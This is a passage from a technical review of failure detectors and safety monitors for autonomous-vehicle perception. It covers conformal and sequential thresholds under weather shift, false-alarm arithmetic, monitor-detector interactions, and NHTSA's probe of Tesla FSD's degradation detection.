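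Separate thresholds brought misses back within the limit everywhere, but at night they produced 117 false positives per image. At ten frames per second, that would give the planner over a thousand wrong boxes every second. There are so many false positives because YOLOv8x misses 11 to 18% of the objects even when it keeps boxes with scores as low as 0.001. These misses use up most of the 20% allowance, so the threshold has to drop until the detector keeps almost every remaining object, along with many background boxes. No threshold can meet a 15% limit where 18% of the objects have no box at all.

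The problem also occurs outside driving. Taylor and colleagues cite a study that used the same method to find nodules in lung scans. The method reached 91% sensitivity with 2.25 false positives per scan on nodules that at least three readers had marked, but needed 118 false positives per scan on a set with less agreement among readers.

Many conformal methods for object detection avoid this drawback by leaving missed objects out of the guarantee. They add margins to boxes or output sets of possible classes, but only for objects that the detector has found. A guarantee that 90% of boxes contain their object therefore doesn't cover a pedestrian the detector missed.

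Separate thresholds also require the car to recognise the weather, but the study's camera-only estimators did not isolate fog. If an estimator fails to detect fog, the car applies the wrong threshold.

### Choosing the exchange rate instead

The researchers therefore propose fixing the price in advance. The user chooses $\lambda$, the number of false positives worth accepting to avoid one miss. If a box has probability $p$ of being a real object, keeping it costs $1-p$ expected false positives, while dropping it costs $\lambda p$. Keeping the box is cheaper when

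$$p\ge\frac{1}{1+\lambda}$$

With $\lambda=10$, the software keeps every box that is at least 9.1% likely to be real. It estimates this probability, $p$, from the detector's outputs, using a model fitted on 21,831 labelled BDD100K images.

With a fixed exchange rate between false positives and missed objects, setting a separate threshold for each kind of weather made almost no difference. The combined penalty for both errors was between 0.98 and 1.03 times that of a single threshold. Restoring a 20% miss rate at night means accepting far more false positives per recovered object than most exchange rates would allow.

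However, the exchange rate does not limit misses, and the probabilities can become inaccurate when the data shift. In DAWN's fog images, 17% of the boxes with probabilities near the 9.1% cut-off were real, so the rule discarded boxes it should have kept. Taylor and colleagues plan to limit misses by applying conformal risk control to $\lambda$.

### Box thresholds and alarm thresholds

The thresholds in the weather study all decide which boxes reach the planner, and none triggers a warning. A detector that meets its 20% limit still misses a fifth of the objects on average, without any sign of it. An alarm threshold applies to a different score, which estimates whether the output as a whole is wrong, and it limits the share of failures that pass without a warning.

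*Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* controls the miss rate of an alarm for the whole image, which differs from the miss rate for individual objects. If two fires are burning and the detector boxes only one, it has missed half of the objects, but the alarm still sounds.

Box and alarm thresholds use the same mathematics but different calibration data. Calibrating a box threshold requires labelled objects, while calibrating an alarm threshold that limits missed failures requires labelled failures of the deployed detector at its operating point. If engineers lower the box threshold in fog, the set of failures changes, so they have to recalibrate the alarm.

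### How far a shift can break the limit

Angelopoulos and colleagues also show that, under any shift, the expected loss can exceed $\alpha$ by at most the sum of the total variation distances between each calibration image's distribution and the new image's. The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event.

This bound is useless for changes in weather. If a classifier correctly recognises 95% of clear images and 95% of foggy ones, the distance between the two distributions is at least 0.9. Under the bound, a detector calibrated to a 20% limit on clear images could then miss everything in fog. A useful guarantee needs either an assumption about the shift or labels from the new conditions.

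### Weighting the calibration images

Weighting assumes covariate shift, a change only in the mix of images. Each calibration image gets a weight $w(x)$, which says how many times more common such images are in operation than in the calibration data. The rule becomes

$$\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i)L_i(\tau)+w(x)}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i)+w(x)}\le\alpha$$

where $x$ is the new image. For example, a calibration set might hold 80 day images and 20 night images, and at some threshold the detector might miss 14% of objects by day and 30% at night. The plain average is 17.2%, which is below 19.2%, so the threshold passes. On a route where half of the images are at night, each day image counts 0.625 times and each night image 2.5 times. The left side of the formula is then 23.9% for a new night image, and the software has to choose a lower threshold.

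Engineers can estimate the weights by training a classifier to tell old images from new ones, which requires no object labels. But if the calibration set contains no foggy images, a foggy image has an infinite weight, and the rule falls back on its most cautious setting. Angelopoulos and colleagues proved the guarantee for known weights and left a full study of estimated weights to future work.

A related method gives less weight to calibration examples that seem unlike current data. Taylor and colleagues report that it cut the miss rate from 24.6% to 19.6%, against a limit of 20%, in artificial data with sudden changes. Its bound includes a distance that is unknown in practice, so the weights are educated guesses.

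### Assuming a maximum shift

Another approach is to set a limit $\varepsilon$ on the distance between the calibration and operating distributions, then choose a threshold whose guarantee holds for every operating distribution within that limit. For total variation distance, this roughly means subtracting $\varepsilon$ from the permitted error.

Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications*, demonstrate this on a simulated F-16 that must stay above 60 feet. They wanted a bound on the prediction error that would hold in 80% of flights, and had 2,000 flights for calibration. Random noise in the height had a standard deviation of 3 feet in the calibration flights and 3.5 feet in the test flights. Ordinary conformal prediction would set the bound at the 1,601st smallest calibration error. With $\varepsilon=0.142$,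 the permitted failure rate shrinks from 20% to about 5.8%, and the bound rises to the 1,885th smallest error. Only this larger bound reached the 80% target in the test flights.

If the assumed shift, $\varepsilon$, is at least as large as the limit on missed failures, no finite threshold can guarantee that limit. For example, a 10% limit with a possible shift of 14.2% would leave the alarm permanently on. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that $\varepsilon$ is often not known exactly beforehand. For a car entering fog for the first time, a realistic $\varepsilon$ would be close to 1.

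### Thresholds that learn from mistakes

Adaptive conformal prediction makes no assumption about the data. It changes the error level $\alpha_t$, which determines the threshold, after every outcome:

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma(\alpha-e_t)$$

Here $e_t$ is 1 after an error and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ sets the speed. With a target of 10% and $\gamma=0.01$, an error lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.009, which makes the system more cautious, and a correct result raises it by 0.001. As Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, explain, the average error over $T$ steps then satisfies

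$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}e_t-\alpha\right|\le\frac{\max(\alpha_1,1-\alpha_1)+\gamma}{T\gamma}$$

With a starting value of $\alpha_1=0.1$, the average error rate could still be as high as 19.1% after 1,000 outcomes. After 10,000, it is within one percentage point of 10%. Since this is a long-run average, an error rate below 10% in sunshine can offset one above 10% in fog.

The method also requires feedback on whether each output was wrong. Lin and colleagues predict collisions of small race cars, so the true outcome is known moments later, once the cars have moved. They assume that the monitor receives error-free data on the map, the car's state and the obstacles. This assumption excludes perception errors, which are the failures that matter here. If the camera misses a pedestrian and nothing else detects the miss, the software records no error ($e_t=0$) and makes an alarm slightly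 less likely in future.

### Betting against the error limit

A sequential test leaves the threshold alone and checks whether the error rate has risen above its limit. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, describe it as a gambler who bets that the limit is broken. The gambler starts with a wealth of 1. After $t$ outcomes with losses $z_i$ between 0 and 1, the wealth is

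$$M_t=\prod_{i=1}^{t}\big(1+\lambda_i(z_i-\varepsilon)\big)$$

where $\varepsilon$ is now the error limit and $\lambda_i$ is the size of the bet, chosen before each outcome. If the error rate stays within the limit, the bets are fair at best, and the wealth has a probability of at most $\delta$ of ever reaching $1/\delta$. This holds however long the test runs.

For an error-rate limit of 10% and a constant bet of 2, each error multiplies the wealth by 2.8 and each correct output multiplies it by 0.8. At an error rate of exactly 10%, the average factor is 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1. If the alarm is set at a wealth of 10 and the error rate stays within the limit, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 10%. If the error rate is 40% from the start, the wealth typically reaches 10 after eight or nine outcomes, but at 20% it takes about 84.

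A long good period can delay detection, because the wealth shrinks with every correct output. Timans and colleagues use a betting rule that stakes nothing while the recent error rate is below the limit. In one test, they slowly mixed photographs of house numbers into a stream of images of everyday objects. A running average of the errors followed the true error rate well but raised too many false alarms. The betting test kept false alarms under control but reacted later.

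The test allows dependent outcomes, but the error rate must stay within the limit at every step, given the earlier outcomes. This is difficult with video because a detector that has just missed a pedestrian will probably miss the same person in the next frame, even if its average miss rate is low. With the bet of 2, three misses in a row raise the wealth from 1 to 22 and trigger the alarm. Engineers who want to monitor the average could use one outcome per scene, but they would wait longer for a result.

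### When the labels arrive

The methods differ most in what they require after the car is on the road:

| Method | What it assumes | Labels needed from operation |
|---|---|---|
| Separate threshold for each condition | exchangeable images within a condition, and a car that recognises the condition | none, but calibration needs labels in every condition |
| Weighting | only the mix of images changes, and all kinds are in the calibration set | none, only unlabelled images |
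| Bounded shift | the shift is no larger than a stated limit | none in use, though checking the limit may need some |
| Adaptive threshold | a more cautious setting never increases errors | one after every output |
| Sequential test | losses lie within known bounds | one for every output it tests |

Timans and colleagues assume that the label arrives after each decision and before the next. A car can sometimes get labels almost this quickly. At 50 km/h, a car that misses a pedestrian at 40 metres may detect the person at 15 metres, about two seconds later, and record the earlier miss. A pedestrian it never detects produces no such record. Lidar can provide imperfect reference answers almost immediately, as in the Milton Keynes drives.

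Human labels are more reliable but can take days or weeks to arrive. If annotators label ten frames a day and return them after a week, the test that needs nine outcomes raises its alarm on about the eighth day. That is soon enough to withdraw a faulty software version from a fleet, but too late to warn a driver.

*The Premise Is the Problem* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites sequential monitors that work with few true labels, or with none if a second model estimates the errors. The second model is a failure predictor, so it is also vulnerable to shift.

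### Shift indicators and loss of coverage

Without labels, engineers can watch for a distribution shift, but detecting one may not tell them how much the guarantee has weakened. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (Lee, 2026) tested conformal prediction on tabular business data from eight supply-chain tasks that went through the same disruption at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Coverage, the share of output sets that contain the correct answer, was supposed to be 90%. It fell by 0.1 percentage points in one task and by 77.1 in another.

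Three standard indicators detected a shift in all eight tasks, but their correlation with the loss of coverage was at most 0.19, so they did not separate harmless shifts from disastrous ones. However, eight tasks are too few to rule out a fairly strong correlation, and one indicator counted as positive above 0.002, although its conventional threshold is 0.1. Still, the result agrees with the image tests in which unfamiliarity was a poor predictor of errors.

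Lee found that a property of the model itself better predicted the loss of coverage. This property, the share of total importance that falls on the model's most important input, had a correlation of 0.85 with the loss across 16 tasks. It worked for models built from sequences of decision trees, but much less well for neural networks, so it offers little help with camera systems.

Adaptive conformal prediction recovered 48 to 72 percentage points of coverage in the three worst tasks, but did so by making its prediction sets very large. In one task with 459 possible answers, the sets contained 74 to 89% of them. The equivalent in a car would be an alarm that catches every failure because it sounds almost constantly.

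### A monitor that shares scores with an adapting model

Some systems use the same prediction errors to update their model during operation and to check whether the updates do harm. Han and colleagues studied such systems in time-series forecasting. Their monitor was also a betting test, but its bets were on how each new error ranked among earlier ones. Its false alarm guarantee requires the errors to be exchangeable.

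Each forecast covered 96 time steps, so consecutive forecasts shared 95 of the 96 true values used to score them. To isolate the effect of this overlap, the researchers simulated data with no harmful change. The monitor raised a false alarm in two or three of 60 runs when every forecast had fresh values, in line with its 5% limit, but in 58 or 59 runs when consecutive forecasts shared values. Using only forecasts 96 steps apart made the guarantee valid again, as long as the model itself did not change.

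On real data, a model that never adapted also set off the alarm, so adaptation is not the only cause. Perception monitors can have the same overlap. Rahman and colleagues' mAP monitor uses ten-frame windows, and successive windows share nine frames. A ranking test on those scores would need windows that start at least ten frames apart to avoid shared frames, and even then the frames would be correlated.

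Adaptation also hid lasting changes. The updated model adjusted to a change within 96 steps and its errors returned to normal, while the errors of a frozen copy stayed high. A manufacturer that lets its perception model adapt on the road would therefore need to also run a frozen copy to detect such changes.

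## How accurate must a failure detector be to reduce risk?

A conformal threshold can limit a monitor's false alarms to 1% of good frames. A camera recording ten frames per second produces 36,000 frames an hour, so the monitor would still flag 360 good frames an hour. At the 5% allowed for KGFP, it would flag 1,800. If each flagged frame triggered a response, limiting false alarms to one every ten hours would require a false-alarm rate of about one in 360,000 frames, thousands of times lower than the rates in the tests described so far.

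### Rare failures and false alarms

Suppose perception fails on one frame in 10,000 and the monitor catches 90% of the failures. In an hour it flags about three failed frames and 360 good ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are true. With failure rate $\pi$, share of failures caught $c$ and false alarm rate $a$, the share of true alarms is

$$P(F=1\mid \text{alarm})=\frac{\pi c}{\pi c+(1-\pi)a}$$

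Catching every failure would raise the share of alarms that are real failures only from 0.89% to 0.99%, while cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.01% would raise it to 47%. AUROC does not depend on how common failures are, so a monitor can have an AUROC of 0.93 in a test even if almost all of its alarms on the road are false.

The failure rate also depends on what engineers count as a failure. *LFA* counts a frame as a failure whenever the object detector misses any object. Failures are then common and most alarms are true, but a car that reacted to every alarm could hardly drive. If engineers count only misses that endanger someone, failures become rare and most alarms are false.

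### Waiting for several alarms

A system can respond to fewer false alarms by reacting only after three alarms in a row. At ten frames per second, a 1% false-alarm rate per frame would produce three in a row about once in 28 hours if false alarms in successive frames were independent. If the monitor also had an independent 90% chance of catching a failure in each frame, the rule would still detect 99.5% of failures lasting one second. The rule delays the response by two frames, or about 2.8 metres of travel at 50 km/h, and misses failures shorter than three frames.

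In practice, however, errors persist from one frame to the next. A bike rack that looks like a pedestrian still looks like one a tenth of a second later. If each falsely flagged frame has a 90% chance of being followed by another, the 360 flagged frames form about 36 episodes an hour, averaging ten frames each. Of these episodes, 81% last at least three frames, so the rule still leaves about 29 false alarms an hour.

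Misses also persist from frame to frame. If the monitor cannot detect the cause of one failure in ten, it misses those failures in every frame, and the share missed stays at 10% however long they last. Engineers can avoid assuming that errors in different frames are independent by counting whole episodes in recorded drives.

### The risk that remains

The remaining risk is the rate of failures that pass without a warning. With $\lambda$ failures per hour and a share $m$ of them missed, it is

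$$r=\lambda m$$

If perception fails dangerously once in 100 hours and the monitor misses 1% of these failures, an unwarned failure occurs once in 10,000 hours. In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) call multiplying the two rates in this way an illusory solution. They explain that it appeals because engineers could estimate each rate separately, which seems to take far less testing than measuring the accident rate directly.

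Showing with 95% confidence that a monitor misses less than 1% of failures takes 299 independent failures with none missed, or 473 with one missed. If the perception system fails once per 100 hours, collecting 299 failures takes about 29,900 hours of driving. At that failure rate, a 1% miss rate means one unwarned failure per 10,000 hours. Testing directly that unwarned failures are rarer than this takes just as long, about 30,000 hours without one.

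Splitting the risk into two factors therefore reduces testing only if engineers can produce failures faster than they occur on the road, for example by simulating fog or injecting sensor faults. The result then depends on how closely the artificial failures resemble real ones. A monitor might miss 2% of failures caused by blur and 60% of those caused by partly hidden people. If blur causes 90% of the test failures and partly hidden people cause the rest, the monitor misses 7.8% of them. If partly hidden people cause 70% of the failures on the road and blur causes the rest, it misses 43%.

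### When the detector and its monitor fail together

Fog can impair both the detector and a monitor that uses the same camera. Suppose 10% of driving is in fog, where the detector fails on 20% of frames and the monitor misses 60% of those failures. In clear weather, the detector fails on 1% of frames and the monitor misses 5% of those failures. Averaged over driving time, the detector fails on 2.9% of frames and the monitor's miss rate is 10.5%. Multiplying the two averages gives undetected failures on 0.3% of frames. The true figure is 1.2%, about four times as high, because most failures occur in fog, where the monitor misses the largest share of them.

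*On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) reports an example with a real car. The researchers, at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), ran five detectors on the same camera images and used the spread of their confidence scores as a warning sign. The car approached a stop sign at 25 mph while a person stood partly in front of the sign. All five detectors missed the sign from 39 metres away down to the stopping distance of 19 metres. Their average confidence and the spread were both close to zero, so an alarm based on disagreement would not have gone off. All five had trained on COCO, which may have made them more likely to miss the same objects.

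In a similar run at 10 mph, the detectors recognised the sign at 28 metres, but their average confidence then fell from about 0.85 to 0.15 at ten metres. This time the spread widened sharply, so a disagreement alarm could have worked.

### Retraining can make a monitor less useful

The share of failures a monitor misses also depends on the system it monitors. Terrosi and colleagues tested this in the CARLA simulator with a neural network that drove the car directly from sensor data. A separate monitor detected obstacles with lidar and applied the brakes. It contained no machine learning and did not change while the network went through five stages of training.

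The researchers ran each version through 2,400 scenarios without the monitor. They then replayed the runs and let the monitor brake during the last two seconds before each crash. The table compares versions 2 and 5, which had the lowest crash rates without the monitor.

| Traffic | Version | Crashes per km, no monitor | Crashes prevented | Crashes per km, with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2 | 0.50 | 76% | 0.120 |
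| Normal | 5 | 0.29 | 57% | 0.125 |
| Twice the vehicles | 2 | 0.69 | 75% | 0.173 |
| Twice the vehicles | 5 | 0.51 | 60% | 0.204 |

With twice as many vehicles, version 5 crashed 26% less often than version 2 without the monitor, but 18% more often when both had it. The same reversal occurred at all four traffic levels. An engineer who assumed that the monitor would prevent crashes as effectively for version 5 as for version 2 would have underestimated version 5's accident rate by 39%.

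If most runs ended in a crash, each figure comes from several hundred crashes, and the drop from 76% to 57% is too large to be due to chance. The small difference in crash rates with the monitor in normal traffic could be due to chance. Terrosi and colleagues stress that their car was unrealistically dangerous and that the numbers don't generalise. Their experiment shows that the effect can happen, but not how often it does.

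The same could happen in perception, because monitors often supply the data for retraining. Ferreira and colleagues note that companies commonly store frames from operation, label them later and retrain on them, and they expect that choosing the frames a monitor flagged will improve safety in the long term. Suppose a detector fails 100 times, its monitor catches 90 of the failures, and retraining on the flagged frames removes 80 of those 90. The monitor still misses ten failures, but only 20 remain in total, so its miss rate has risen from 10% to 50%. An engineer who still assumed a 10% miss rate would expect only two missed failures.

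In that example, retraining only reduces the number of alarms. The car becomes more dangerous if retraining also introduces new failures that the monitor misses. Engineers therefore have to test the detector and monitor together after every update.

### Safety gained and driving lost

The monitor in that experiment also raised false alarms on 0.4 to 1% of time steps, or 144 to 360 an hour. These false alarms had no consequences because the researchers allowed braking only immediately before a crash. On the road, sudden unnecessary braking can cause a rear-end collision, and frequent stops make a car much less useful.

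Guérin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures that include such costs. Engineers score every test case for safety, $S$, and for progress with the journey, $M$. They do this for the system without a monitor, with the monitor, and with perfect perception, then average the differences:

$$\text{safety gain}=\overline{S_{\text{monitor}}-S_{\text{none}}}$$

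$$\text{residual hazard}=\overline{S_{\text{perfect}}-S_{\text{monitor}}}$$

$$\text{availability cost}=\overline{M_{\text{none}}-M_{\text{monitor}}}$$

The safety gain and the residual hazard add up to the hazard without a monitor. If each missed failure reduces safety by one point and each false alarm reduces progress by one point, the safety gain divided by the failure rate is the share of failures caught, and the availability cost divided by the share of good outputs is the false alarm rate.

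The researchers applied the measures to an emergency braking system in CARLA. A pedestrian stepped out between parked cars in 53 runs, in which they disturbed the camera images with smoke, rain, sun flare and other effects. The monitor stopped the car if image contrast fell too low or if a box appeared implausibly between frames. They scored the same monitor by frames and by accidents:

| Scored by | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
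|---|---|---|---|
| Detection errors in each frame | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents and time spent driving | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

Measured per frame, the monitor caught 76% of the errors, with a false alarm rate of about 9%. But it prevented only half of the roughly eight accidents that would have happened in the 53 runs without it, and the car lost 80% of its driving time. In the simulation, an alarm stopped the car until the end of the run, so the car could lose nearly all of the run's 220 frames to one early false alarm. A car that slowed down briefly would lose less time, so the best false alarm rate depends on how the car responds to an alarm.

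False alarms can also reduce safety directly. In a second test, a drone had to choose an emergency landing site from a camera image. Its monitor rejected 80.5% of the unsafe candidate sites, but the safety gain was only 0.108 when the researchers scored the site where the drone landed. When the monitor wrongly rejected a good site, the drone sometimes had no better one to choose.

### Detection before the stopping distance

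A detector that recognises a stop sign too late has still failed, even if most of its frames are correct. Vassilev and colleagues therefore compare detection with the distance a car needs to stop. With speed $s$ in km/h, reaction time $t$ in seconds and friction coefficient $f$, the stopping distance in metres is

$$d=\frac{s\,t}{3.6}+\frac{s^2}{250f}$$

At 30 mph (48.3 km/h) with a one-second reaction time, the car needs 25.8 metres to stop on dry asphalt ($f=0.75$) and 50.7 metres on wet asphalt ($f=0.25$). The average confidence of the five detectors must reach 0.75 before the car is that close, then stay above it.

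In one simulated approach in clear weather, a parked ambulance hid part of the sign. Confidence was near zero at the dry stopping distance and did not pass 0.75 until the car was about 13.5 metres from the sign. The car covers 13.4 metres during its one-second reaction time, so it would start braking as it reached the sign. The rain simulations also used the dry stopping distance, which makes the criterion too lenient for them.

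Any delay before the monitor raises an alarm adds to the reaction time in the formula, so one extra second adds 13.4 metres.

Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Characteristics Distance*, measure how far away a detector is still reliable. They multiply the confidence of a box by its IoU with the true box to get a quality score $y$, and model how its average and spread change with distance $x$. The perception characteristics distance (PCD) is the greatest distance at which the quality is high enough with sufficient probability:

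$$\text{PCD}=\max\{x : P(y>y_{\min})>p_{\min}\}$$

A car braking for pedestrians might use low limits to detect them early, at the cost of less reliable detections. To compare detectors, the researchers average the distance over many values of $y_{\min}$ and $p_{\min}$. They tested five detectors on a track in Virginia with artificial rain, using one red car and one dummy pedestrian. These are average distances in metres for three of them:

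| Target and detector | Clear day | Rainy day | Rainy night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, Grounding DINO | 92.7 | 86.6 | 29.6 |
| Car, Deformable DETR | 104.9 | 57.2 | 3.8 |
| Pedestrian, Grounding DINO | 22.4 | 12.6 | 14.1 |
| Pedestrian, GLIP | 27.4 | 34.5 | 24.2 |

Deformable DETR had the longest range for cars on a clear day and the shortest on a rainy night. Ranking the detectors by average precision gave a different order in some conditions. On the rainy night, DyHead had a slightly higher average precision for cars than GLIP (0.144 against 0.133), but its average distance was 21.5 metres, compared with 37.3 metres for GLIP.

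None of the five detectors had an average detection distance for pedestrians above 34.5 metres in the rain, well short of the 50.7 metres needed to stop from 30 mph on a wet road. A car might still avoid the pedestrian, because lower quality limits would give longer distances and the researchers had not adapted the detectors to driving. GLIP also had a longer range in daytime rain than in clear weather, which is a reason for caution about results from a single dummy.

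Engineers could use such distances to limit a car's speed instead of raising alarms. By the NIST formula, a car can stop within 92.7 metres from about 108 km/h on a dry road, but within 29.6 metres from only 35 km/h on a wet one. A car using Grounding DINO could slow down on a rainy night without working out which frames are wrong. Its speed limits would have to be stricter than these average distances allow, though, because detection that is reliable only half the time is not safe enough to set them.

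### Failures that affect the planned path

Failing to detect a car parked across the street may have no effect on a journey. In *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems*, Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues (2025) present an offline metric that accounts for this. They predict every road user's movement over the time the autonomous car needs to brake in the current weather, plus 10%. They count a missed object as safety-critical if it would come closer to the car than a required safety distance. They then estimate how severe a collision would be, and a miss that would probably be fatal reduces the frame's score to zero.

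That metric requires ground truth. Antonante, Veer and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles*, designed a run-time version that starts when another monitor has already found a perception failure. If radar detects an obstacle that the camera missed, the software constructs an alternative scene containing the obstacle. It then predicts many possible futures for both scenes and gives each a cost, which is higher the closer the car comes to a collision. With $A$ as the cost in the perceived scene and $B$ as the cost in the alternative one, the added risk is

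$$R=P(B>\theta\mid A\le\theta)$$

In the most accurate version, 99% of the futures in the perceived scene have a cost of at most $\theta$. The alarm goes off if $R$ exceeds 0.9 with 90% confidence, which means that what looks safe in the perceived scene would usually be dangerous in the alternative one.

The researchers inserted failures into 100 simulated scenarios, 24 of which ended in a collision. The alarm caught 22 of the 24 and went off in five of the 76 harmless scenarios. A more cautious method, which assumes that other road users will steer towards a collision, caught 23 but raised about 71 false alarms. Considering the planned path and the likely behaviour of others therefore removed more than 90% of the false alarms but missed one more collision.

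The median warning came 3.0 seconds before the collision. A car travelling at 30 mph towards a stationary obstacle needs a warning 1.9 seconds ahead on a dry road and 3.8 seconds ahead on a wet one, so the median warning would be early enough only on the dry road. The software took 0.29 seconds on average to assess a scene.

These results assume that another monitor has found the failure and worked out what the scene might really contain. In the tests, the alternative scene was the true scene with a little noise. If the other monitor caught 90% of dangerous failures, the two together would catch about 83%. The sample is also small, and with two misses in 24, the true share missed could be as high as 24% at 95% confidence. Nearly a quarter of the inserted failures led to a collision, far more than one would expect on the road, so a larger share of the alarms would be false in normal driving.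 At the false alarm rate in these tests, a car with one harmless perception failure a minute would get about four false alarms an hour.

### Offline error and driving outcomes

Engineers often choose between driving models by their offline error, so it matters how well that error predicts driving performance. To test this, Aich and colleagues measured the error of 82 models on recorded drives, then had each model drive 36 routes in CARLA. Each model's driving score was the share of a route it completed, multiplied by a penalty for collisions and other infractions and averaged over the routes. These models plan the car's movements straight from sensor data, so the results do not apply directly to object detectors.

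One offline metric classifies steering as left, straight or right and counts how often the model predicts the wrong class. Its correlation with the driving score was 0.22, so it explained about 5% of the variation between models. Another metric, which counts errors larger than 10% of the correct steering angle, had a correlation of 0.56. Both had looked promising in an earlier study with simpler routes.

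The link is weak partly because errors of equal size can have very different consequences. A vehicle may drift a metre to the left harmlessly but hit a car in the next lane if it drifts a metre to the right. Small errors also accumulate when the model drives, because each one changes what the camera records next.

Aich and colleagues improved the prediction by giving more weight to errors made when the model was uncertain. They measured uncertainty with dropout and multiplied each model's error on an image by a power of the variance in its outputs. The correlation rose to 0.69, about 0.08 above the best earlier metric, and to 0.80 when they measured uncertainty with an ensemble instead. Even 0.80 leaves more than a third of the variation unexplained. The 82 models included early training stages and copies with up to 30% of the network switched off, and bad models are easy to tell from good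 ones. The correlation would probably be lower among the few strong candidates a company would consider.

In tests with small remote-controlled vehicles, the weighted error correlated most strongly with every driving measure in short indoor scenarios with traffic lights and moving obstacles. On longer outdoor routes, the plain error in steering and throttle predicted the driving score better.

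## What do standards require, and what has happened in cars on the road?

Tesla's driver assistance software, Full Self-Driving (FSD), has a failure detector that runs in ordinary traffic. It is meant to detect when glare, fog or dust has impaired the car's cameras and warn the driver, who remains responsible for driving. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), is investigating whether it detects these problems and warns drivers in time.

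### Nine crashes in poor visibility

The case began in October 2024, when NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) listed four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust with FSD switched on, one of which killed a pedestrian. The agency first asked whether FSD reacted properly to poor visibility. On March 18, 2026, it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis (EA26002) and narrowed the question to the failure detector, which it calls the degradation detection system.

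The opening document for that stage, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), confirms the figures in press reports. It lists nine crashes, which killed one person and injured another. NHTSA learned of seven from mandatory crash reports or the media, and of two from Tesla. The vehicle count of 3,203,754 is an estimate of all cars equipped with FSD, not of cars known to have a fault. NHTSA also planned to analyse six newer incidents that may be related.

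In the crashes it had reviewed, NHTSA found that the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras "and/or" gave no alert until immediately before the crash. These faults need different fixes. Software that never detected the glare needs a better detector, but if it detected the glare and warned the driver too late, the fault may lie in the alarm threshold or the design of the alert. NHTSA has not published how many of the nine crashes involved each fault.

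NHTSA told Tesla in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (July 2, 2026) to list the visibility alerts before each crash, classify them as visual, visual and audible, or "non-driver facing", and give the time between the last alert and the crash. A "non-driver facing" alert ten seconds before impact, for example, would show that the software had recognised the problem without telling the driver. The letter covers any crash in which FSD was on at some point in the 15 seconds before impact, so a crash still counts if the car switched FSD off just beforehand.

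Tesla's answers also revealed more crashes in similar surroundings. In each, according to NHTSA, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it, and the failure detector gave no warning or warned too late. The perception system and its failure detector thus failed together, and both depended on the same cameras.

None of this is a ruling that the cars are defective. NHTSA writes that the data "raise concerns" and, in its letter, refers to an "alleged defect". It is also impossible to tell from nine crashes how often the failure detector misses poor visibility, because nobody outside Tesla knows how often it worked. The agency requested monthly mileage for each driving mode, which would give the crash rate per mile with FSD, but it didn't request the separate mileage for fog or glare needed to calculate a rate in those conditions.

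### Tesla's changes and its answers

Tesla developed the degradation detection system in 2021, when it began dropping radar and relying on cameras alone. It started work on an update on June 28, 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash and seven months after the crash itself. Tesla's analysis found that the update, if installed, might have affected three of the nine crashes, though not necessarily prevented them. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

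According to NHTSA, Tesla also made the "FSD Degraded" alert less conspicuous in 2024 by changing its colour from red to yellow and removing its chime. This could make sense if most alerts were false, since drivers learn to ignore frequent false alarms, but if many were true, removing the chime took away a useful warning. The agency asked Tesla why it did this. It also asked for every change meant to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes increased missed detections.

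The letter requests the figures needed to judge this: true and false positives, true and false negatives, and the alarm threshold, for both the original failure detector ("Legacy Vision Failsafe") and a later version ("Vision Failsafe Ranker"). Tesla must also state how many training and test examples showed fog, glare or dust, the maximum distance at which the system detects objects in each condition, and the time between an obscured area coming into view and the software recognising it.

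One NHTSA request concerns an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. Its contents are not public. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) speculates from the title that the document almost certainly shows radar catching hazards that cameras miss. The same article quotes Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, arguing that ordinary radar adds more noise than information, although he conceded that high-resolution radar combined with cameras would be better than cameras alone. Even if he is right about driving, removing radar took away a second view of the road that a monitor could have compared with the cameras.

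Little of Tesla's defence is public. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), Tesla asked NHTSA to keep its marked answers secret permanently, arguing that competitors could use them. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that a later reply has no public version. According to a Bloomberg report carried by TTNews, Tesla did not immediately comment when asked about the upgraded investigation.

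Tesla's answers to the July letter were due on August 12, 2026. NHTSA extended the deadline to September 23 for eight of the 24 answers, including those on the crash details, the design of the alerts and the radar document (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). The investigation appears to have still been open in early December, but the most recent evidence is only a machine-written commentary dated December 5, *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (试驾备忘录, 2026), which discusses it as a current case. An engineering analysis can end with or without a recall.

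### Standards for known limits

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own cars, and NHTSA steps in when it suspects a defect. Several voluntary standards describe what a manufacturer should do before that point.

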